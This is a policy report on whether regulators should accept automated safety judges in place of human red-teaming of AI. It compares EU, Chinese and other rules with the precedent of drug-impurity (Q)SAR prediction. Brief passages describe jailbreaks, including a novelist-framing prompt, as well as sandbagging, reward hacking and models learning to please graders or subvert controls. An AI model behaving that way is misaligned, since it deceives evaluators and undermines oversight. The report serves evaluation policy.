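# Regulatory acceptance of automated safety judgments in place of human testing of AI

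## What is being replaced when a model grades a safety test?

Red-teaming is an attempt by people or models to make an AI system fail. Developers do it before a release to learn what harmful things the system can produce, and they now give much of the work to other AI models. A regulator who wants evidence of safety therefore has to decide whether to accept a model's judgment where a human test used to be the only option.

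The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Cybersecurity later borrowed it for hired attackers who try to break into a network. In AI, a tester typically gets a list of things the model must not do, then tries one prompt after another until it does one of them. Participants at a workshop that CSET held in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red-teaming. Human testing is also limited because, like automated testing, it can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

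### Finding failures and grading them

A red-team exercise involves two jobs. The first is finding possible failures by writing prompts, following up, and changing approach when the system refuses. The second is grading, which means deciding whether an output counts as a failure. The two are easy to confuse because one person often does both within the same minute.

Suppose a shopping site's AI assistant must not write fake product reviews. A tester asks for a five-star review of a kettle she has never owned, and the assistant declines. She tries again, saying that she is a novelist and that a character in her book reviews kettles, and the assistant writes four enthusiastic sentences. The tester has found a response that may break the rule, and somebody now has to judge it. The sentences would pass for a real review on the site, but she requested them as fiction, and the site's written policy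 may not settle the question.

A model can do either job. It can write thousands of variations on the novelist's story when told to obtain a fake review, and it can return "violation" or "no violation" when given the policy and the kettle text. A developer can also automate one job and leave the other to people.

When people both attack a model and grade the results, their grades are not very consistent. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. After each conversation the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded. Three reviewers then graded each transcript in a sample of 1,000 again. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more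 than chance would produce. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55. The researchers called this "poor to fair" agreement. They also doubted whether some graders knew enough to grade the attacks, since a person who knows no chemistry can't easily tell whether a set of chemical instructions would work.

A model was already doing some of the grading in that study. The researchers had trained it on the workers' choices between pairs of replies, and it gave every reply a harmlessness score. Larger models were no easier or harder to attack than smaller ones according to the workers' own ratings, but one group of systems became steadily harder to attack with size according to the grader's scores. The researchers had trained that group to score well with this same grader, so some of the improvement may be an artifact of how it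 was measured.

Earlier the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had automated both jobs in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote test questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive text checked the answers. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies to half a million questions as offensive, or 3.7%. This figure is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful, so a different classifier would have produced a different number from the same conversations.

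Developers now use such methods routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, describes tests in which attacker models wrote jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which people and a model share the work. Anthropic's policy experts specify a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics, an older Claude model plays that user over a long conversation, and the result is graded against a rubric. In a separate test of political even-handedness, with 1,350 pairs of prompts, a Claude model does the grading.

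One reason for the change is that manual red-teaming is expensive and slow at scale, as Ganguli and colleagues noted. Another is the expertise it requires. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists this as a limit of red-teaming, since people will need to know more and more to judge the outputs of more capable models correctly. Grading also takes judgment in that account, because after a campaign somebody must work out whether an example breaks an existing policy or shows the need for a new one.

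### Safety classifiers and LLM judges

An automated judge is any model that labels an AI system's output as harmful or acceptable. There are two main kinds.

A safety classifier is a model trained specifically for this labelling. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people build the traditional kind by collecting thousands of examples, labelling them safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training the model to tell the two groups apart. The policy is never part of the input, so the model has to infer it from the labels. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but if the shopping site decided that reviews in novels were fine, it would have to gather new examples and train again.

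An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade outputs against written criteria, so the site would change the rule by editing a paragraph. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites a systematic 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that capable models could evaluate at scale, though with systematic biases. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports that the method has since become the default way to score safety tests, and describes it as flexible and sensitive to context but expensive in large volumes.

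Researchers sometimes test LLM judges and safety classifiers side by side. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, compares three general models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) with three specialised ones, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard for classification, so it counts as a safety classifier, but it takes a written policy as input each time, much like an LLM judge. Although this makes it flexible, OpenAI reports that traditional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

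Both kinds depend on human judgment. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts, and that Meta trained Llama Guard 4 partly on human preference data. Researchers also use human judgment to check the judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) puts agreement with humans first among the things to measure, because LLM judges were originally meant to replace human annotators. Researchers then score the judge's verdict against a human label, called the reference label. Where people disagree as much as the reviewers in Ganguli's study did, a mismatch may be an error in either the verdict or the reference label.

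### Sorting, supporting, substituting

Automated safety verdicts can be used in the same three ways as new diagnostic tests in medicine. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these uses: a *triage* test is run first so that some patients need no further testing, an *add-on* test is used in addition to the existing tests, and a *replacement* test takes the place of one of them.

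The most modest use of a model judge is sorting cases for people. The judge goes through everything, and human graders read what it flags. Perez and colleagues recommended using any classifier that raises many false alarms only to surface candidates, which people or other classifiers then check. A sorting tool can raise many false alarms and still be useful if it misses very few real cases. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, give the example of a triage test that catches 999 of every 1,000 patients with a disease and clears only 30% of those without it. The test is still useful because the cleared 30% can go home. But nobody examines the people who go home, so for them the triage test has already replaced the later one. In the same way, a model judge replaces human graders on any cases it passes that people don't review.

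Automated verdicts can also be used as evidence alongside human tests. Anthropic reports the numerical scores from its simulated conversations, and its policy experts separately read transcripts in each area and describe what they find. This gives the experts some chance of catching mistakes in the automated testing.

In full substitution, an automated verdict replaces the human test, and nobody repeats the work. Some research already operates this way. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied entirely on LLM judges and automated detectors to count its attacker model's successes. The paper says that human evaluation would have been preferable, but that for some of the attacks only a specialist could have told whether the output was harmful.

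We focus on full substitution because it is the only use in which a regulator gives up the human result altogether. Drug-impurity regulation is the precedent because ICH M7, the international guideline on mutagenic (mutation-causing) impurities in medicines, was the first international guideline to accept predictions from chemical structure in place of a biological test when assessing risk to human health. In *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*, Honma (2025) recounts this history and argues that such a prediction, when correctly applied, is scientifically equivalent to the experiment and not just a screening tool.

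### Mostly right, and missing most of the harm

Suppose the shopping site collects 1,000 outputs from its assistant (the figures here are invented). Careful human graders read all of them and find 20 fake reviews. An automated judge then labels the same 1,000 outputs.

| | Harmful (fake review) | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Judge passes it | 14 | 962 | 976 |
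| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 14 fake reviews that the judge passed as safe are false negatives. The 18 harmless outputs that it flagged are false positives. Three rates follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags: 6 of 20, or 30%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful: 6 of 24, or 25%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of passed outputs that are truly harmless: 962 of 976, or 98.6%.

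When harm is rare, a judge's accuracy and negative predictive value mostly reflect that rarity. The judge here had an accuracy of 96.8%, correctly flagging 6 of the 1,000 outputs and correctly passing 962, yet it missed 14 of the 20 fake reviews. A program that passed every output without examining it would have an accuracy of 98%. Its negative predictive value would also be 98%, only slightly below the judge's.

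Harmful responses are often rare in these tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), and to 99.53% in the company's consumer app. Roughly one response in 20 failed in the first setting and one in 200 in the second, under grading that Anthropic describes as deliberately conservative. The invented 2% lies between these two failure rates.

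Researchers may measure judges on test sets with a quite different mix of harmful and harmless outputs. In the *CompanionSafe* test set, 528 of 857 examples are unsafe, or 62%. Suppose the invented judge behaves as before but receives 1,000 outputs, half of them harmful. It catches 30% of the harmful ones, so it flags 150 and passes 350. It flags just under 2% of the harmless ones, about 9, and passes 491. Precision rises from 25% to 94%, and negative predictive value falls from 98.6% to 58%. Although the judge hasn't changed, anyone who applied either figure from one setting to the other would be badly misled. Sensitivity doesn't automatically change with the mix, but Korevaar and colleagues caution that it, too, typically varies with the setting and with how people use the test.

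To make a judge miss less, Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold at which the classifier labels a text harmful, which reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A regulator can't ask for high sensitivity alone, because a judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. In sorting, the extra false positives take up reading time, but in full substitution there is no reader to dismiss them, so each one stays on the developer's record as a failure.

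False negatives are harder to notice. Xie and colleagues point out that patients who test negative often get no further investigation, so their true condition stays unknown and estimates of how common the disease is come out too low. The same would happen at the shopping site if its staff checked only the 24 flagged outputs. They would confirm 6 fake reviews and put the failure rate at 0.6%, when the true rate is 2%. To find the other 14, someone would have to read the 976 outputs the judge passed.

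## What do AI rules now say about who or what must do the testing?

Few regulators have set rules on who must read the outputs that an automated judge passes. Among the AI rules of the European Union, China, the United States, Britain and Singapore, only a Chinese standard sets a number of outputs for people to grade. None of these rules has an equivalent to ICH M7, which lets drug companies submit computer predictions about an impurity instead of running the laboratory test.

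A rule might require people to run the evaluation, write the attacks or grade the outputs. A company could meet a requirement for qualified staff while a model read nearly all of the outputs. Requiring an outside evaluator doesn't ensure that people do the grading either, since an outside firm can use an automated judge as easily as the developer can.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing by providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The article mentions neither human testers nor automated ones.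 A company that used models for all its attacks and grading wouldn't breach the wording by that alone, but it would still have to defend its methods as state of the art.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, details one way to comply with Article 55. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. A company that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the market, and Appendix 3 governs the model evaluations in that assessment.

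Appendix 3 first requires rigour, which means that results must be accurate within the test setting, serve as a fair proxy for the model's behaviour outside it, and be reproducible. The Code's glossary gives examples of how a company might show accuracy, such as guarding against biased labels by blinding its human annotators or reporting how often they agree. The Code therefore treats human grades as something to check, which seems right given how little the reviewers in Ganguli's study agreed. The glossary entry gives no similar example for a model grader, such as reporting its sensitivity against human labels.

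The appendix then covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Companies must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by "sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose. If likely attackers use models to write their jailbreaks, a developer whose red-teamers typed every prompt by hand could fall short of the first requirement. The elicitation clause may therefore push companies towards automated attacks, though the Code doesn't state this and leaves open how those attacks should be graded.

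The staffing rules in the Code require human involvement. Teams responsible for evaluations must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code's indicative qualifications are a PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A model can't hold these qualifications, so a company can't make one responsible for the whole evaluation. But a qualified team could design a test, have a model grade 100,000 outputs and inspect a few dozen itself. Appendix 3 doesn't specify who or what labels each output, so it wouldn't rule this out if the team could show that the results were rigorous.

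Companies must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exemptions. The first covers a company that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which may be one that has already gone through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared.

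The exemption for similar models comes closest to letting an automated score replace a human test. A company using it must show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. Software can score many such benchmarks, so a low enough score could help excuse the company from outside scrutiny. But the company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The benchmarks also measure what a model can do, whereas an automated judge assesses whether something the model wrote was harmful.

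Elsewhere, the Code gives automated evaluations as an example of the "lighter-touch" tests that companies run at set points throughout a model's life, such as on a certain date or after a certain amount of training computation. These tests needn't meet Appendix 3, and a worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment, so they work much like a triage test in medicine. Whatever the lighter tests show, the company must complete the full assessment before release. That assessment can still include automated methods. The Code's examples of suitable methods include benchmarks, question-and-answer sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance at a task. Some of the testing must be open-ended, with the aim of finding behaviour that nobody expected.

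A company that relied on an automated judge would have to describe in its report to the EU's AI Office how it scored each relevant evaluation, and state whether it uses the model to evaluate other models. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few for catching a judge's mistakes. In the invented example of the shopping site, the judge wrongly passed 14 of 1,000 outputs, and a random five would include at least one of those 14 only about 7% of the time. A regulator would need to read roughly 190 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but it would need its own graders to make use of it.

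In one of the Code's recitals, the statements of principle that precede its commitments, the signatories agree that a company's method merits consideration for wider adoption if the company can demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes by more efficient means. A developer could cite this in favour of using an automated judge instead of human testers, but it would have to work out for itself what counts as a demonstration, because the recital sets no test for equal outcomes.

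### China

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is far more specific. It was issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates, and applies mainly to generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It supports the process companies use to register those services. CSET, which translated the standard into English in May 2026, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

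The standard lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination by region or occupation, and disclosure of trade secrets. Assessors test a service using a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the rest. The bank needs updating every month. The assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and grade the answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 at random for a technical check that uses methods such as keywords and classification models. The keyword library must hold at least 10,000 terms and needs updating every week.

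An answer is clean if it contains none of the 31 risks. The sample sizes and pass marks are as follows.

| What the assessors check | By hand | By technical means |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions; at least 90% clean | At least 1,000 questions; at least 90% clean |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | At least 300 questions; at least 95% refused | No separate check |
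| Refusal of questions the model should answer | At least 300 questions; at most 5% refused | No separate check |
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | At least 4,000 items; at least 96% clean | At least 10% of the data; at least 98% clean |

Under this method, a classifier's result can't replace a manual one. A service complies only if it reaches the required score on both tests, so a perfect classifier score wouldn't make up for 89% in the manual test. In medical terms, the classifier is an add-on test. The standard relies entirely on people to test refusals, even though refusals are probably among the easier things for software to recognise.

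The standard is less strict than it looks, because the method is in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires at least 90% of the model's output to be clean and points to the appendix for a way to measure this. A provider that measured the rate with a classifier alone would depart from the reference method, but it is hard to tell whether the provider would also fail the requirement.

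The main text is more permissive about training data. Before collecting data from a source, and again afterwards, a provider must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A note lists manual, keyword-based and classifier-based spot checks among the possible methods but doesn't require a provider to use all of them, so an automated check could apparently be enough at this stage. But someone other than the original annotator must review and approve every safety annotation, a labelled example that teaches a model to behave safely.

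The pass mark for training data is 96% when checked by hand and 98% when checked by technical means. The standard gives no reason for the difference, but a higher mark makes sense for a tool that misses things. Suppose 4% of the data is bad, and a classifier catches half of it with no false alarms. People would find the data 96% clean and the classifier would report 98%, so the data would just pass both checks. For the model's own answers, the two marks are the same. The same classifier would pass a service with 20% harmful answers, because it would catch only half of them and report 90% clean. The manual check would stop that service. A company that dropped the manual check would be relying on a classifier of unknown quality, because the standard's instructions for building classification models call for coverage of all 31 risks but set no minimum accuracy.

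The assessors could measure the classifier's accuracy with little extra work. If both checks draw 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, about 500 questions will be in both samples by chance. Running the classifier on the answers that people had already graded would show how many harmful ones it missed. The standard doesn't require this comparison, so a provider can follow the procedure without learning whether its classifier's judgments match those of its staff.

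### The United States, Britain and Singapore

The advice on testing from American federal bodies is not binding. In its *Generative AI Profile* (2024), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described several ways to staff a red team, including combining people and AI. NIST noted that AI-led red-teaming can cost less than using people alone, and that people and models may be better at drawing out different kinds of harm. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations. Because neither document requires developers to run human tests, neither can exempt them from doing so.

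State law mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the results of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside evaluation or specify whether a person or a model should grade the tests. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach after amendments that brought it closer to California's. A developer could comply with either law while relying on automated grading, provided that what it published about its testing was true.

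Britain's AI Security Institute has great expertise in testing advanced models but no power to demand a test, so it examines them by agreement with their developers. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter recommended its recruitment as an example for Europe, but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, has legal powers. The Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to assess the risk of illegal content, but it doesn't prescribe a red-team exercise or a type of grader. Ofcom's 2024 discussion paper on red-teaming generative AI is not binding.

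Singapore also relies on voluntary guidance, but it directly addresses the use of models as graders. The main report of its Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025), in which specialist firms tested AI applications already in use, advises testers to use LLM judges with skill and caution. Government institutes have also run joint trials comparing LLM judges with human graders, but the trials don't provide a pass mark that a regulator could apply.

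### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In the United States, recent moves towards outside human scrutiny have come mostly from company promises. At the end of September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. A promise to bring in auditors does not settle whether they will grade anything themselves.

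Anthropic had already begun arranging for embedded evaluators, who work within a company and can see its internal systems and documents and talk to staff. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedded evaluation, including red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them.

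In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company lets outsiders study safety material and publish reasoned conclusions because it can't publish all of the material itself without helping malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The same article cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, who argued that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

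In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator reading the public version would therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points where another expert might have read the evidence differently.

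OpenAI's version is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot is six weeks of on-site work starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, and Transluce accepts no payment for it. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for further access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI declined and whether the redactions affected its conclusions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

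Transluce cautions that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of partners and accepts that it plausibly meets the looser commitment in the White House accord. The pilots also fall short of GovAI's September recommendation of continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

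In these pilots, outsiders will examine the tests themselves, which is the part most relevant to automated judging. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. Its staff will have many past transcripts and could regrade some by hand, though the published terms don't commit them to it. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether OpenAI's evaluations can bring out a model's attempts to subvert the controls on it. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked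 for. A model that has learned to please graders may get a better verdict from an automated judge than its behaviour deserves, which is a reason to examine the graders too.

Regulators may never see the most useful results of this work. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms don't provide for any public authority to receive them.

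## How did drug regulators come to accept computer predictions in place of a laboratory test?

Drug regulators accepted computer predictions when they adopted ICH M7 in 2014, partly because nobody could test every impurity in the laboratory and partly because the laboratory test's results were unusually easy to predict.

Chemically synthesised drugs contain traces of other substances, some left over from manufacturing, such as starting materials and reagents, and others formed when the drug breaks down in storage. These impurities don't benefit the patient, and some can cause mutations that lead to cancer. Kruhlak (2014), a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed out in the talk *Regulatory Use of (Q)SAR Models for Assessing the Safety* that monitoring patients won't reveal this harm in time, because it may take many years to appear. Toxicologists generally assume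 that no dose of a mutagen is completely safe, since a single mutation could start a cancer. As Honma explains, regulators therefore can't apply their general impurity limits to mutagens.

Developing one drug can mean assessing hundreds of impurities, according to *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* (Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues, 2020). Before testing an impurity in the laboratory, chemists must isolate it or make a pure sample. This takes time, and it may be impossible if the substance is unstable or present only in traces. The ICH M7 guideline also covers impurities that are likely to form, so a company may have to assess a substance that nobody has found in the drug. A computer prediction needs only the substance's chemical structure.

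### The test that companies can skip

The Ames test, which Bruce Ames developed in the 1970s, uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations. The bacteria have a faulty gene that stops them making an amino acid they need to grow. A laboratory exposes them to the chemical on plates that contain almost none of that amino acid. Only bacteria in which a new mutation has restored the gene can form visible colonies, so extra colonies suggest that the chemical causes mutations. Laboratories generally call the result positive if a treated plate has at least twice as many colonies as an untreated one. A full test uses five bacterial strains and five concentrations, with and without liver enzymes, because some chemicals become mutagenic only after the body processes them.

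*An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (Honma, 2020) gives several reasons why the Ames test suits prediction better than other toxicity tests. Chemists understand the mechanism, since mutagens generally have structures that react readily with DNA. Laboratories have also accumulated more results from the Ames test than from any other toxicity test, and a yes-or-no result is easy to compare with a prediction. Different laboratories agree about 85% of the time, so the test is also fairly reproducible. But the reference labels contain errors. Under the doubling rule, for example, a chemical is labeled negative even if it reliably raises the colony count 1.9-fold.

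Regulators use the Ames test as a proxy for cancer risk in people, but some chemicals test positive through mechanisms that exist only in bacteria. The computer predictions that ICH M7 allows cover only the result of this test and don't have to establish whether a drug is safe.

### Rules and fragments

Toxicologists call this kind of prediction (Q)SAR, for (quantitative) structure-activity relationship. ICH M7 requires two methods, one rule-based and one statistical.

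In a rule-based method, experts list the parts of a molecule that tend to make it mutagenic, called structural alerts. Aromatic amines, for example, have a nitrogen group attached to a ring of carbon atoms, and the body can convert that group into a form that binds to DNA. A bulky group next to the nitrogen can hinder this, so the experts may add an exception. The software then searches each new structure for these alerts and exceptions.

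A statistical method learns from test results without rules from experts. One commercial program that Kruhlak describes breaks chemicals with known results into all their fragments of 2 to 10 atoms. It identifies the fragments that occur mainly in mutagens, then looks for other features that strengthen or weaken their effect. To assess a new impurity, the program breaks it up in the same way, compares the fragments with those it identified earlier, and calculates a score. It also warns if the impurity contains fragments missing from the training data.

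A toxicologist could look for published alerts by eye, but ICH M7 doesn't accept a negative finding on that basis alone. Published alerts also tend to be too broad. Between October 2014 and February 2017, the FDA used models and expert review to assess 910 structures that published alerts had flagged, and judged 357 of them negative (Kruhlak, 2020, *US FDA Experience in the Regulatory Application of (Q)SAR*).

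The guideline requires the two methods to "complement each other". Kruhlak's 2014 talk says this means using different algorithms and different descriptions of a molecule, so that one program may catch what another misses. Methods that meet this requirement may still not be independent, because developers often build their models from the same public Ames results. A gap in those results can cause errors in both.

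The two kinds of program do seem to miss many of the same mutagens. In the 2014 talk, Kruhlak presented the FDA's results from testing three programs on about 3,700 chemicals from outside their training data. The rule-based program missed 25% of the mutagens and one of the statistical programs missed 18%. If those misses had been independent, both programs would have missed only about 4.5% of the mutagens, but both missed 11%. The two statistical programs both missed 9%, so combining the two kinds caught no more mutagens than combining two programs of the same kind. A rule-based method does have other advantages. Experts can read the reasons for its predictions, and its rules can draw on companies' confidential test results without revealing them.

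### From a list of impurities to a decision

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, wrote the guideline. The procedure in FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), the American edition, runs as follows:

1. The company lists the impurities that it has identified and those likely to be present.
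2. It searches databases and published studies for Ames results and data on cancer in animals. If these are good enough to classify the impurity, no prediction is necessary.
3. Otherwise, it runs both a rule-based and a statistical method.
4. It combines the two results. If both are negative and the impurity is within each model's applicability domain (the range of chemicals for which its predictions have known reliability), the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without further testing. An alert from either method prevents this automatic pass, and expert review can help to resolve unclear or conflicting results.
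5. It assigns the impurity to one of five classes and acts accordingly.

| Class | What the company knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The impurity causes mutations and cancer | Keeps it below a limit calculated for that chemical |
| 2 | It causes mutations, but there are no data on cancer | Keeps it below the general limit for mutagens |
| 3 | It has a structural alert unrelated to the drug's structure, and there are no mutagenicity data | Keeps it below the general limit or runs an Ames test |
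| 4 | It shares its alert with the drug or a related compound that tested negative | Treats it as non-mutagenic |
| 5 | It has no alerts, or there are enough data to dismiss them | Treats it as non-mutagenic |

An Ames test result takes precedence over a prediction. If a company tests a Class 3 impurity, a negative result moves it to Class 5 and a positive one moves it to Class 2. The company can instead skip the test and accept the general limit. If it can show that the manufacturing process reliably removes the impurity, it may not have to measure the impurity in the finished drug.

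Companies therefore have little reason to test impurities unless the models flag them. Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018) note in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* that companies have generally run Ames tests only on Class 3 impurities. Routine use of the guideline will reveal false positives far more readily than false negatives, as at the shopping site whose staff checked only flagged outputs.

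Class 4 requires a closer chemical comparison. Suppose a drug and its impurity are both aromatic amines, and the drug tested negative. If the drug has a bulky group shielding the nitrogen and the impurity doesn't, the drug's result is weak evidence about the impurity. FDA's *Protecting Public Health Using Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships and Expert Knowledge* (2024) found Class 4 arguments in 14 of 109 cases that the agency's specialists reviewed. Common faults were using a comparison compound that wasn't similar enough, had little or no test data, or had tested positive.

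Under the guideline, two negative predictions are enough for an impurity that patients take in amounts of up to 1 milligram a day. Above that amount, the company may need to consider other tests for genetic damage if the treatment is long-term. The guideline excludes some products, including biological medicines and drugs for advanced cancer. It is not binding in the United States, where a company can use another approach that satisfies the law.

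### What a model has to document

Any software may supply the predictions if it follows five principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A companion document, FDA's *M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023), explains how they apply to ICH M7:

- The model must have a defined endpoint, meaning one stated outcome to predict. Here, developers should train it on results from the standard Ames protocol.
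- The algorithm must be unambiguous. Developers should disclose it and make clear whether the model is rule-based or statistical, although Honma's 2020 review notes that commercial developers often don't disclose these details.
- The model must have a defined applicability domain, and users should get a warning when it lacks the information for a reliable prediction.
- Developers must measure its performance. They should check how well it reproduces its training data and how well it predicts results for other chemicals, and show that it hasn't simply memorised the examples.
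- The model should allow a mechanistic interpretation, if possible, so that an expert can judge whether the features behind a prediction could plausibly cause mutations.

Under the principle on performance, a model must be "sufficiently predictive" of Ames results, but neither the guideline nor the companion document sets a minimum sensitivity. Regulators have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. They can ask for a standard report on how the developer built and validated the model, and they are more likely to need it for software they don't know well.

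The company also has to document its use of the model. For each impurity, the recommended summary includes the chemical structure, the result from each method, any Ames data, the final class and the supporting evidence. The summary can also give the software's name and version. Kruhlak's 2020 talk adds to this list a detailed explanation of any expert judgment and, where possible, the original output files.

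The version matters because developers usually update these models every year, while six or seven years can pass between a company's application to begin human trials and its first application to sell the drug. Hasselgren and colleagues ran successive versions of six models, covering four to eight years of updates, on 3,367 chemicals resembling drug impurities. In every model, fewer than 5% of predictions changed from negative to positive over the whole period. None of the chemicals had Ames results to check the predictions against, so the study measured only how stable the predictions were. Companies don't have to rerun every prediction after each update, but the questions and answers recommend doing so before the first marketing application. Predictions from models older than ICH M7 are generally unacceptable.

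### The 1.5-microgram limit

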